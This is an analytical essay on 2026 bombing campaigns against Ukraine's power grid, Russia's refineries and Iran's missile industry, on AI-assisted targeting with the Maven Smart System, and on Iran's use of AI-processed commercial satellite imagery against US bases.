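Russian troops seized Europe's largest nuclear plant in 2022, so 6 GW of the 19 GW that Ukraine lost in the first year, almost a third, was lost to capture rather than bombing. Ukraine's three other nuclear plants make up about half of its remaining capacity, and Russia has spared them while hitting almost every other power station. Russia knows where they are, so the risk of a nuclear disaster has probably held it back.

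Russia damaged about 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity in 2024 and more than 9 GW in the winter of 2025/26. It could do so only because Ukraine kept repairing its plants, in what Stubbe and colleagues call a "cycle of destruction and repairs". Without repairs, capacity would have fallen from the 17.6 GW forecast for October 2025 to about 8.6 GW. The actual low was 2 to 3.5 GW higher. By early March 2026, crews had partly restored 3.5 GW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026).

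Power supply was still far short of the 18 GW that Ukraine needs on a very cold day. Across the regions surveyed, power cuts averaged almost 12 hours a day on February 8, then fell below two hours by early March. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that several outages lasting days left about 2 million people in Kyiv without heating. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials, including the former defense minister, over the strikes of the first winter.

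### What kept the system running

Ukraine shoots down many Russian drones and cruise missiles, but only the American Patriot system can stop ballistic missiles. OSW counts about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors delivered to Ukraine since 2022. Manufacturers make about 620 a year, and the first two weeks of the 2026 war in Iran used up more than that. According to Aris, Ukraine had run out of interceptors by August, just as Russia doubled its monthly ballistic missile launches.

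Repair crews have fixed some of the damage from strikes that got past air defenses. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that more than 14,000 people worked on repairs last winter and that more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Crews often restored transmission equipment within hours or days. *Now on the 1,657th day* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a single company reconnected more than 900,000 homes in one week around the start of September 2026.

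Crews also needed equipment to install. Over the winter, Ukraine's equipment stores received 1,713 tons from foreign partners and sent almost twice as much, 3,336 tons, to energy companies. They must have drawn heavily on stocks, which Ukraine had to rebuild before the next winter.

Imported electricity covered about a fifth of Ukraine's consumption that winter. In January 2026 the government raised the cap on wholesale prices, which made it more profitable to sell power to Ukraine, and average imports rose from 775 to more than 1,700 megawatts. The extra 925 megawatts was about as much as all the small generators Ukraine had installed over the winter. The IEA notes that Russia also needs more effort per megawatt to attack small plants.

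Imports also made up for damage to a target that looks much like the industrial web theorists' ideal. In April 2022 Russia badly damaged the only Ukrainian refinery still operating. Traders found other suppliers that year, and in 2025 they brought in 8.2 million tons of gasoline and diesel. Russia had correctly identified and hit a critical node, but Ukraine's western neighbors had plenty of fuel to sell.

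Ukraine was also lucky that the winter of 2024–25 was mild. *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (IEA, September 2024) warned of a shortage of up to 6 GW if peak demand reached 18.5 GW, but demand peaked at 16.5 GW.

### How Russia changed its attacks

Stubbe and colleagues describe how Russia changed its targets in the energy system. In the first winter it mainly attacked the transmission grid, perhaps because it still hoped to occupy the country and use the power stations. From the second winter it also attacked the stations, which take longer to repair, and from 2024 it attacked gas production too. In the winter of 2025/26 it concentrated on the heat and power supply of large cities.

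Russia also hit some sites again after they were repaired. In September 2025, 19 drones severely damaged a power station that Ukraine had just rebuilt after an attack in spring 2024. In April 2026, OSW warned that Russia might pause its large-scale strikes until the autumn, then hit repaired plants when crews would have no time to restore them before the cold.

*Russia prepares new mass attack on Ukraine's energy infrastructure, Zelensky says* (Heins, 2026) reports that low-level attacks continued throughout the year before mass attacks returned for the fifth winter. On October 13, Russia significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that regional governments had drawn up plans to keep essential services running, but these were only 47 percent complete at the start of September.

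### Russian refineries, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine's first wave of refinery attacks did limited damage. Reuters estimated that drones had shut about 14 percent of Russia's refining capacity at the end of March 2024, and repairs cut this to about 10 percent within weeks. During another wave in August 2025, Reuters estimated that at least 17 percent was shut.

The attacks of 2026 were much heavier. In Meduza's *Is Russia's fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026), Sergey Vakulenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center estimates that monthly gasoline output fell 24 to 36 percent between March and July, from 3.5 million tons to between 2.25 and 2.65 million. He estimates that diesel output fell 27 to 32 percent. Grojec, in *Russia Is Grappling With Its Worst Nationwide Fuel Shortages In Years*, found that more than half of Russia's regions were short of gasoline.

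Damage also lasted longer than in 2024. In June, industry sources expected a major refinery to stay shut for at least six months after repeated strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026).

Even so, Russia made 3.4 million tons of gasoline in October, almost as much as in March. Ukraine resumed regular attacks in late October, after an energy ceasefire announced by President Trump collapsed. Reuters counted drone attacks on 16 major refineries between October 30 and November 25. Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026) reports that output dropped to 2.5 million tons that month.

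### Capacity hit and fuel lost

Published estimates of the damage in November range from 20 to 55 percent, largely because they measure different things.

| November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Refining capacity at the plants hit by November 10 | 30% |
| Largest refineries disrupted by November 18 | 43% (15 of 35) |
| Fall in crude oil processed since late October | 45% |
| Capacity out of action, according to President Zelensky | 55% |
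| Fall in daily gasoline output from October to November | 24% |
| Shortfall of gasoline output against domestic demand | 20% |

The 30 percent figure, from Meduza's *Reuters: Ukraine has knocked out 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026), is a share of nameplate capacity, the most that plants could process if they all ran normally. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) gives the figures for November 18, and YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026) reports Zelensky's claim.

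Zelensky's 55 percent is compatible with the 45 percent that Reuters' sources gave. The 45 percent uses October's output as the baseline, by which time Ukraine had already done a lot of damage. Russia's refineries were processing about 700,000 tons of crude a day in late October, and a fall of 45 percent leaves 385,000 tons. That is 59 percent below their nameplate capacity of 930,000 tons.

Refineries rarely run at full capacity, so shutting one need not reduce total output if others can process more. Russia nominally had 230,000 tons a day of spare refining capacity in October. If the 15 disrupted refineries were of average size and had shut completely, the rest could still have processed about 530,000 tons a day, or 76 percent of October's level. Actual processing fell to 55 percent, so much of the spare capacity was probably unusable, perhaps because earlier attacks had damaged it.

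Gasoline supply to drivers fell less than refinery output did, because Russia imported fuel. Gasoline demand in November is usually below 3.1 million tons, so output of 2.5 million left a gap of about 0.6 million. Imports of 370,000 tons by sea, mostly gasoline, and 130,000 tons from Belarus would cover most of it. Yet the share of filling stations with gasoline in stock fell from 90 percent on November 10 to 49 percent on November 29, according to an app that collects drivers' reports. The shortage was probably worst at the end of the month and far from the ports. The app may also overstate the shortage, and Vakulenko has warned against drawing broad conclusions from a similar service.

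Russia classifies detailed output figures, and outside analysts disagree widely. In August Vakulenko put the fall in refining at 25 to 28 percent, while the commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev put it at 65 to 70 percent and said that optimistic estimates helped to prolong the war. Vakulenko replied that losses on Shiryaev's scale would have left ordinary Russians with no gasoline. The October recovery supports Vakulenko's estimate, because an industry that had lost two-thirds of its output could hardly have returned to near-normal gasoline production in two months.

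### Exports, revenue and the army

According to Baystreet.ca's *As Ukraine Cripples Russian Refining, Global Diesel Markets Pay the Price*, Russia banned exports of gasoline, jet fuel and diesel to protect supplies at home. It lost the higher price of refined fuel but could still export the unrefined crude, as long as its ports could handle it. The Russian state also earns much more from taxing crude production than from refining, so damage to refineries costs the government less than the lost fuel would suggest. The war in Iran also raised energy prices in 2026. Ukraine has hit ports too, which probably threatens revenue more directly, and The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports that those attacks restricted exports.

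Tanks, trucks and military trains run mainly on diesel, and Russia makes more diesel than it needs. In the autumn of 2026 it was exporting some under an agreement with Trump, even as filling stations ran out of gasoline. If Russia can still export diesel, it can presumably keep its army supplied. As with German coal in 1944, civilians feel the shortage first, and Russia has not yet had to choose between supplying fuel to drivers and supplying it to the army.

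Russia's campaign has not had a clear military effect either. Aris mentions emergency factory shutdowns, which may have kept Ukraine from making some weapons, but its forces have kept fighting. Civilians have suffered most of the harm, as they did when the coalition cut off Iraq's electricity in 1991.

### The repair race

Russia damaged more than 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity in about five months last winter, or about 1.8 GW a month. Ukrainian crews partly restored 3.5 GW in that time, or 0.7 GW a month. At that rate, they could have kept up only if Russia had done about 60 percent less damage. When attacks eased, repairs outpaced damage, so capacity rose from 12 GW in mid-2024 to the 17.6 GW forecast for October 2025.

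In November 2026 Ukraine attacked 16 of Russia's 35 largest refineries in 27 days. If it kept up this pace, each would come under attack about once every two months. Using the raid-and-repair calculation from the Allied oil campaign, and assuming that each attack shuts a refinery completely, average output would depend heavily on repair time:

| Time needed for repairs | Average output with one attack every two months |
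|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 88% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 17% |

The assumption exaggerates the damage, since Aris points out that Ukraine's drones can damage a refinery but not destroy it. Ukraine compensates by repeatedly sending large waves of drones at the same plants, which costs $1 billion a month by some estimates.

Cheap drones have been less effective on their own against equipment that crews can repair quickly. Between January 1 and February 24, 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at facilities of Ukraine's grid operator. OSW says crews could usually repair drone damage to large facilities within about 12 hours. If drones hit a facility every day and crews repaired it in 12 hours each time, it would still provide 75 percent of its normal service. Drones matter more when many strike one place, as in the attack on the rebuilt power station, or when they damage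 something that takes months to replace. They also use up interceptors and leave crews less time to repair missile damage.

### Did better target choice help?

Russia probably gained something by changing its targets. Attacking power stations instead of transmission equipment caused losses that lasted months rather than days, and attacking heat supplies made last winter the hardest of the war. Voloshin (2026) reports in *Running on empty* that Ukrainian drone crews now aim at whatever Russia will find hardest to replace, and that repairs are falling behind. Vakulenko disputes part of this, saying that Russia makes most of the damaged equipment itself.

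Russia and Ukraine each seem to have learned how long repairs take, rather than where the targets are. Their attacks grew heavier over the same period, so the figures can't separate the effect of better aim from that of more missiles and drones.

The attacks on Russia's refineries in the autumn of 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of attack volume. Ukraine had been studying and attacking the same refineries for more than two years, so it can't have learned much about them between mid-October and mid-November. Yet gasoline output, which had nearly recovered by October, fell by a quarter once regular attacks resumed. Conversely, Ukraine's power system recovered in 2025 while attacks were lighter, even though Russia knew as much about it as before.

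## How far did AI-supported strikes cripple Iran's missile industry in 2026?

The United States and Israel could fly over Iran in 2026 much more freely than Russia and Ukraine could over each other's power stations and refineries. Between February 28 and a ceasefire on April 8, they flew nearly 19,000 sorties against some 24,000 targets, according to *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French research institute Ifri. American forces used an AI-supported system to prepare targets. One declared aim was to dismantle Iran's ballistic missile forces, including the factories that supplied them. Seven months after the attacks on those factories stopped, Iran was reportedly making up to 50 missiles a month.

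### What the Maven Smart System does

The U.S. military started Project Maven almost a decade ago, and its early work focused mainly on software that recognizes objects in images. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines data from many sources on one screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, says the system's tools combine intelligence reports, pick out and track objects, compare possible plans, match weapons to targets, estimate the harm to people nearby and help assess the damage afterward. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. During the war in Iran, the system also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

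Maven therefore helps locate targets, choose weapons for them and assess damage. It is much less clear whether it helps anyone decide which industry to attack. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether striking more targets brings victory.

The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, is the source of most published figures on its speed. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a Ukrainian summary of her reporting, gives fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with its image recognition, and 5,000 once the military added language models. Hvylya describes the first two figures as targets hit, but GZERO Media describes the last two as targets the system could process. The 5,000 must refer to targets processed,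 because American forces never struck anywhere near that many in a day.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 13,000 within 38 days, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the same total after one month. Either way, American forces struck an average of between 340 and 430 targets a day, less than a tenth of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process.

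After the first day, the speed of processing targets probably did not set the pace of the campaign. Aircraft, weapons and commanders' choices are more likely to have limited it. Processing targets faster than forces can strike them can still be useful, since commanders with 5,000 candidates can pick the best 400, and crews can act on a report before it goes out of date. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. But the published figures do not show how much work "processing" a target involves, or how many of the 5,000 would be worth striking.

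### Which factories the attackers chose

The best public account of the attack on the missile industry comes from Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London. His *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (2026) counts the sites that Israel and the United States attacked between 2024 and 2026: more than 40 belonging to the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 that made cruise missiles, and more than 20 that made drones. They also hit dozens of supporting sites, including universities and factories that also supplied civilian industry.

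Lamson finds that the attackers concentrated on "bottleneck" elements, at stages from making major parts to final assembly. The Air Corps Tactical School taught a very similar approach in the 1930s. The planners of 2026 also knew some of the critical targets in advance, because Israel had attacked Iranian missile production in the two previous years.

Sites of this kind make up only a small part of the 24,000 targets that Ifri counts. One site can contain many separate targets, so these sites' share of the bombs was larger than their share of the list. Still, some 80 missile and drone sites and a few dozen suppliers make a list not much longer than the sixty or so targets that the Washington committee recommended in 1943 without computers. Analysts could have studied each Iranian site for months. Maven's speed probably mattered more for the thousands of other targets, especially those that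 moved.

### What officials claimed and what Iran still had

American and Israeli leaders announced early that Iran's missile industry was finished. The statements in the table come from *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*.

| 2026 | Who | Claim or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March | Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Iran has "no ability to produce ballistic missiles" |
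| April | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | U.S. strikes have "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base" |
| November 9 | President Trump | Nearly 85% of Iran's manufacturing capability destroyed |
| November 10 | A Western official, to Bloomberg | Up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the prewar rate; at least 1,700 left |
| November 15 | U.S. officials, to The Wall Street Journal | 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles left |

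The November estimates are rough. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that American officials had low confidence in theirs, because it is hard to track how many missiles Iran has in storage or ready to launch. But they were sure that the stockpile was still formidable. Even an estimate wrong by half would contradict Hegseth's statement that Iran could no longer build missiles.

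The "half the prewar rate" figure is also uncertain because estimates of the prewar rate vary widely. *Always Be Casting* (Parkin 2025) compares two estimates from before the Israeli attack of June 2025. Israeli intelligence reportedly expected about 240 medium-range missiles a month, a figure that depended on a new plant Iran had yet to complete. An American intelligence official put the rate at 50 ballistic missiles a month. Bloomberg's source implies about 100 a month for early 2026. A rate of 50 a month is about four-fifths below the Israeli estimate but equal to the American one.

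Trump's figure of 85 percent for lost manufacturing capacity could be compatible with the lower output. If Iran made 100 missiles a month before the war and lost 85 percent of its capacity, the remaining factories could make parts for 15 a month. Old parts or imports would have to supply the other 35 needed to reach 50. As with Russia's refineries, the output a country loses to bombing can be very different from the capacity it loses.

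The figures for the whole arsenal are harder to reconcile. Cregor (2026), in *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal*, reports that Israel estimated Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, and that Bloomberg Economics counts at least 2,200 launched since. That leaves at most about 300. Seven months of production at 50 a month would raise the total to about 650, before subtracting any missiles that the bombing destroyed, but the November estimates start at 1,500.

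At least one of these numbers must be badly wrong, or they count different things. The Israeli figure may cover only missiles that can reach Israel, while the others may include shorter-range ones. Iran may have had many more missiles than Israel thought, or it may have made or imported more since. Lamson told Bloomberg that public estimates were "all over the map". In 1943 Allied analysts had similar trouble estimating Germany's stock of ball bearings, although they knew where the factories were.

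### How Iran kept making missiles

Iran's biggest missile plants are still out of action, but Croucher says Iran continues production by using parts it stockpiled before the war and parts it can still buy abroad. Lamson also thinks Iran can assemble new missiles and drones, "perhaps hundreds or even thousands" of them, from finished components. He does not say how many would be ballistic missiles.

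The size of that stock determines how long the output can last. The table assumes that Iran began assembling 50 missiles a month in mid-April 2026.

| Parts in stock (invented figures) | Every missile built from old parts | Half of the missiles built from new or imported parts |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for 300 missiles | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enough for 1,000 missiles | 20 months | 40 months |
| Enough for 2,000 missiles | 40 months | 80 months |

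If the stock was at the low end and Iran had no other source of parts, the stock would have run out in October 2026. If it was 1,000, output could continue until the end of 2027. Because a missile needs all its parts, the part in shortest supply limits output, however many of the others Iran has stored.

Imports could make the stock last much longer. According to American sanctions and court records, Iranian buyers work through chains of brokers and front companies in other countries, often hiding the destination from the original manufacturer. The United States has blockaded Iran, but Croucher finds that the supply lines still appear to be open. No public estimate shows how many missiles a month they support. Western intelligence officials have also reportedly said that Russia is sending Iran strike weapons, though the types and quantities are unclear. Bombing factories does not stop supplies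 from abroad, just as it did not in North Vietnam.

Iran also kept much of its arsenal underground. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*, summarizing a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the strikes often only collapsed the entrances to missile bases, so the weapons inside survived and Iran could dig them out. Satellite pictures showed workers clearing tunnel entrances, in one case within weeks of the bombing.

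The published evidence on Iran's underground sites is mainly about storage, so it explains how missiles survived better than how Iran made new ones. In November the Revolutionary Guard, which runs Iran's missile program, released a video of what it called a new underground "missile city", with missiles and launchers inside. The video did not show where the site was, and Croucher notes that it may not be new. Iran may also assemble missiles underground, and Lamson thinks parts could be stored there.

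Repairs at ordinary factories seem to have contributed less. Iran had partly rebuilt one supplier of missile parts by July, but Lamson expected that plants making more advanced parts could take months or years to restore. The attackers stopped bombing the missile and drone industries in April, which gave repair crews about seven months by mid-November, compared with the four months Schweinfurt had after October 1943.

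Stockpiled parts are the best-supported explanation, because they account for new missiles even while the main plants are idle.

### The argument that the damage was severe

Lamson does not think Iran's missile industry has recovered. He finds that the attacks severely degraded its research, production capacity and supply chains. Iran lost much of the ability to make missiles without foreign help, which it had spent decades trying to build. He dismisses Iran's claims of continuous production as probably bluster, or at most evidence that it is assembling missiles from finished parts. Designing better missiles after losing research centers and specialized plants is much harder than assembling existing models.

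Assembling missiles from stock also adds less to Iran's strength than the monthly figure suggests, because Iran already owned the parts before the war. Once they run out, it will need working factories or foreign suppliers. On this view, the bombing succeeded, but the results will appear later.

Some arithmetic still supports this view. At a prewar rate of 100 missiles a month, Iran would have made about 850 between the start of the war and mid-November. If it made none until mid-April and 50 a month afterward, it made about 350. The attacks would then have kept Iran from making about 500 missiles, equal to a fifth of the arsenal Israel had estimated. The number is smaller if the prewar rate was lower or if assembly continued during the war.

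Output in 2027 should help settle the argument. If it drops while Iran is still trying to build missiles, Lamson's reading will look right. If it holds steady or rises, Iran will probably have repaired its plants or secured enough imports. Some Israeli officials already fear a return to hundreds of missiles a month. Ifri's May study judged the campaign against Iran's ballistic missiles a partial success, which still seems fair.

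### The target list that ran out

The United States resumed bombing in July, this time along Iran's southern coast and around the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was attacking ships. Trump paused the strikes on July 24, after two weeks. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), citing Axios, Admiral Cooper had advised that American forces had already struck most of the campaign's designated targets.

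Some accounts treat this as evidence that the United States had run out of targets in Iran. O'Connor compares it with remarks by LeMay, who had led the B-29 raids on Japan, during the Korean War, and by Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, during the war in Afghanistan. But Cooper's list covered only the limited campaign around the strait. He also said that about 20 percent of the targets the military had identified for the spring campaign remained, and that attacking them would mean returning to major combat. If the 13,000 targets struck in the spring were the other 80 percent, about 3,000 were left.

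Cooper's advice suggests that difficulty finding targets did not hold the Americans back in July. They had thousands of targets in reserve. For their narrower aim, they had hit most of the targets they thought worth hitting, and Cooper said this had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. But Iran could still threaten the strait, and he saw no purpose in continuing the strikes at that level.

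Other pressures contributed to the pause. The Irish Times' *US halts Iran attacks for third night* (2026) reported warnings to Trump about "dwindling munitions". General Dan Caine, the US military's most senior officer, was worried about a shortage of interceptors. Bloomberg Economics estimated that Iranian attacks had used up at least 1,000 of the newest Patriot interceptors by November, or more than 18 months' production. Omani diplomats were also negotiating with Iran to reopen the strait, and regional officials said the pause was meant to protect those talks.

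A target list can also run out because the attacker doesn't know about the remaining targets. In 1991 the coalition could have destroyed every Iraqi nuclear site on its first list and still missed most of the program. The uncertainty about Iran's missile numbers suggests that American analysts may not know where all its missiles and spare parts are. If so, better intelligence about storage sites might have helped more than a longer list of factories.

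### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. O'Connor gives a toll of 156, including 120 children.

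The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite pictures that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, at least ten years before the strike, so old information could have led planners to treat the school as part of the base.

Journalists citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. RUSI's analysts also think faulty historical data was the likely cause. They call it a human error made worse by cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian deaths, but they are almost certain that AI tools played some part in preparing the strike. By November 26 the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation. Until it does, outsiders cannot know whether Maven proposed the building as a target,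 who received which warnings, or how long anyone spent checking.

The likely error resembles the one behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when American databases still listed the embassy at its old site. Such mistakes predate AI, which might help prevent them by comparing every target with recent pictures. But speed leaves less time for checking, since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Manson describes an Army targeting specialist who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had chosen each target.

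Even a small error rate would mean many mistaken strikes at this scale. If 1% of the 13,000 targets had rested on outdated information, American forces would have struck 130 places in error. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody has published the real rate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI that only copies existing military practice can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

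### The four tests

Iran's missile industry was already on the planners' target list. Israel had attacked it in 2024 and 2025, and Lamson's count suggests that the attackers hit sites at every main stage of production. Identifying factories better could have added little, though the attackers may have lacked important information about where parts were stored.

The weapons generally hit the factories but were less successful against the underground bases. The attackers usually knew where the entrances were but could not destroy what lay behind them, as with the German submarine pens.

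Iran's missile output fell, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much, because the prewar rate is in dispute. By November output had reportedly recovered to half its prewar rate, and stockpiled parts had probably made up for much of the loss. Whether output stays down depends on what happens when those parts run out.

Lost production had little effect on Iran's forces during the fighting. At 100 missiles a month, the factories would have added about 130 missiles during the 40-day spring war to an arsenal of 2,500 or more. Even if the attackers had shut every factory on the first morning, Iran could have fought on with the missiles it already had, as Iraq did in 1991. The loss matters more for a later war. Iran kept attacking American forces and ships after the ceasefire, so the campaign had not removed the threat when it ended.

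The weak point was therefore mostly the cushion of finished missiles and spare parts, together with the tunnels that protected it.

### What would have happened without AI?

American forces struck faster in 2026 than in any earlier precision campaign, but they had advantages besides AI. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so their staffs could prepare the first thousand targets in advance. Earlier attacks had already weakened Iran's air defenses. Guided weapons let a single flight destroy more than one target, and Ifri's figures imply about 1.3 targets per sortie. Manson, who knows the system better than most outsiders, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

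The closest available comparison is Israel's June 2025 campaign against the same industry, eight months before the 2026 attack. Iran rebuilt its stockpile after that campaign too. But Israel had already been using AI-assisted targeting for years, and the 2026 attack was much heavier because the United States joined in from the first day. Comparing the two campaigns therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from that of more aircraft and bombs.

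To measure what Maven added, an outside analyst would need to know which targets its users found that other staff would have missed, how many of those targets American forces hit in time, and what Iran lost as a result. The published totals count only targets struck, so they would look the same whether AI had found targets nobody else could find or had only shortened the paperwork on targets analysts had known about for years.

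## Did AI-processed open-source images make Iran's strikes on US bases more effective?

Iran's 2026 counterattacks on American bases come closer to testing AI and open-source intelligence than the American strikes on Iran do. A Chinese company used AI to analyze satellite pictures of the bases and posted the results online. Within days, Iranian missiles and drones were hitting some of the same places.

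Iran's targets were bases rather than factories, so the case is relevant to locating targets, hitting them and checking the damage, but not to which industry to attack or how long an enemy's stocks last.

### What MizarVision published

The company, MizarVision, started in Hangzhou in 2021 and owns no satellites. Its software identifies and counts aircraft, ships and other equipment in pictures from other sources, and combines the pictures with public flight and ship tracking data. FlightGlobal reports that MizarVision first posted on X on February 24, 2026, four days before the war. Over the following days, the company posted the positions of two American aircraft carriers and counts of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere.

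On February 27, AI-processed open-source images showed dozens of American aircraft at a Saudi air base. Iran fired on the base less than 48 hours later and fatally wounded an American service member, according to Duveiller's 2026 study for Ifri, *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*. The timing suggests the images may have helped, but the base was no secret, and Iran had strong reasons to attack it even without them.

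Duveiller cites an Australian report from April, which said that, according to US intelligence, Chinese satellite pictures of bases were helping Iran. She considers it established that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used satellite pictures to prepare its strikes, but says only that MizarVision's may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese pictures. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, The Washington Post found American officials and intelligence experts divided over whether companies like MizarVision were a real threat.

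In May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. According to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*, the United States accused Chang Guang, a satellite operator, of photographing bases at Iran's request and Earth Eye of supplying Iran with imagery. It accused MizarVision only of publishing information about American military activity.

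MizarVision boasts on its website that it "exposed" how American carrier groups refuel, but it has not answered reporters' questions about its clients or sources. The Chinese government denied any involvement and said the companies' pictures came from open sources, which it called normal practice in the market. MizarVision's boasts may be exaggerated. It also says it followed the American buildup against Venezuela's president months before US forces captured him, yet analysts say the operation caught Beijing off guard.

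Nobody outside the company knows whose pictures it used. Planet Labs, an American firm whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, said it had checked and found that the wartime pictures were not its own. Its competitor Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese buyers, and Airbus denied an American congressman's claims about its dealings. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers nevertheless said most of the pictures were American or European. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the company buys many of them from Chang Guang.

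### How much damage Iran did

Journalists have counted the damage in several ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) gives the Washington Post's count, and Graphic Online's *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war* gives the BBC's. Reo, Magdy and Toropin did the Associated Press analysis, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), which also reports the Pentagon inspector general's findings.

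| Investigator | Period in 2026 | Damage found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | February 28 to April 14 | 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites | Iranian satellite pictures, checked against European and American ones |
| BBC | First three months | 20 sites in eight countries | Videos, foreign satellite pictures and older Planet ones |
| Associated Press | Through August | More than 115 damaging strikes at 26 sites | Pictures from several providers and four regional officials |
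| Pentagon inspector general | April to June | Hundreds of buildings and other structures | Official review |

The totals differ partly because one strike can damage several buildings. The Post started with 128 pictures from Iranian state-affiliated media. It confirmed 109, set aside 19 that it could not check, and found no sign of manipulation. Its reporters then found ten more damaged structures in Planet's pictures. All these counts are probably too low, since investigators could count only visible damage.

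Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS who reviewed the pictures for the Post, called the attacks precise and said there were "no random craters indicating misses". He may be right, but he was judging from pictures that Iran chose to publish, and Iran had little reason to publish misses. The Associated Press, which used images from several providers, also described Iran's opening attacks as accurate.

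The counts don't give a hit rate, because nobody has published how many weapons Iran fired at the bases. The 115 damaging strikes would mean a success rate of 50% if Iran fired 230 weapons, but only 5% if it fired 2,300. American forces had used at least 1,250 of their two main types of long-range interceptor by April 8, so Iran must have fired many weapons that never arrived. Cancian also said that defenders sometimes let a missile land where it would do little harm, and that commanders may have made empty areas look occupied.

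Better weapons could also explain the accuracy. Duveiller writes that Iran's missiles were far more accurate than in its June 2025 war with Israel, and that some experts credit guidance from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Drones also tend to land closer to their aim point than missiles. The evidence would look the same whether Iran had newer images or used old maps with better-guided missiles.

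Iranian strikes on American bases had killed seven service members and injured more than 400 by late April. Commanders moved most personnel out of range at the start of the war and later moved many aircraft and air defenses out of the Persian Gulf. But Cancian and other experts did not think the attacks had significantly limited the American bombing of Iran.

### Where else Iran could have looked

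Iran had several other sources of intelligence about the bases. The Post reported in March that Russia was giving Iran information for targeting American forces. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* summarizes a CNN report from September that the help may have included pictures from Russian spy satellites. When asked about such help, Defense Secretary Hegseth acknowledged that adversaries were passing on some intelligence.

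Iran may also have had a Chinese-built satellite of its own. The Financial Times reported in April that the Revolutionary Guard had bought one, called TEE-01B, in late 2024 for about $37 million. Its images reportedly show details about half a meter across, and it photographed American bases before and after the March strikes. Asia Times notes that the story relied on documents said to be leaked from Iran's military. The Chinese company that reportedly provided the ground stations denied knowing that Iran used them, and China's foreign ministry denied any state role.

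Duveiller argues that the Guard needed outside help because its own declared satellites cannot show details smaller than several meters across. But Iran also has Khayyam, a satellite that Russian companies built and Russia launched in 2022. The Space Review puts its resolution at about 0.7 meters and says Iran very probably used it against the bases. If so, Iran could take sharp pictures without MizarVision or TEE-01B, at least until it lost the ground stations that received the pictures.

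In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Vandermeersch (2026) found that publicly available online maps and US military photographs reveal sensitive details about four of the most heavily damaged bases. Experts told Bellingcat that this could have helped Iran, but that Iran had other sources too.

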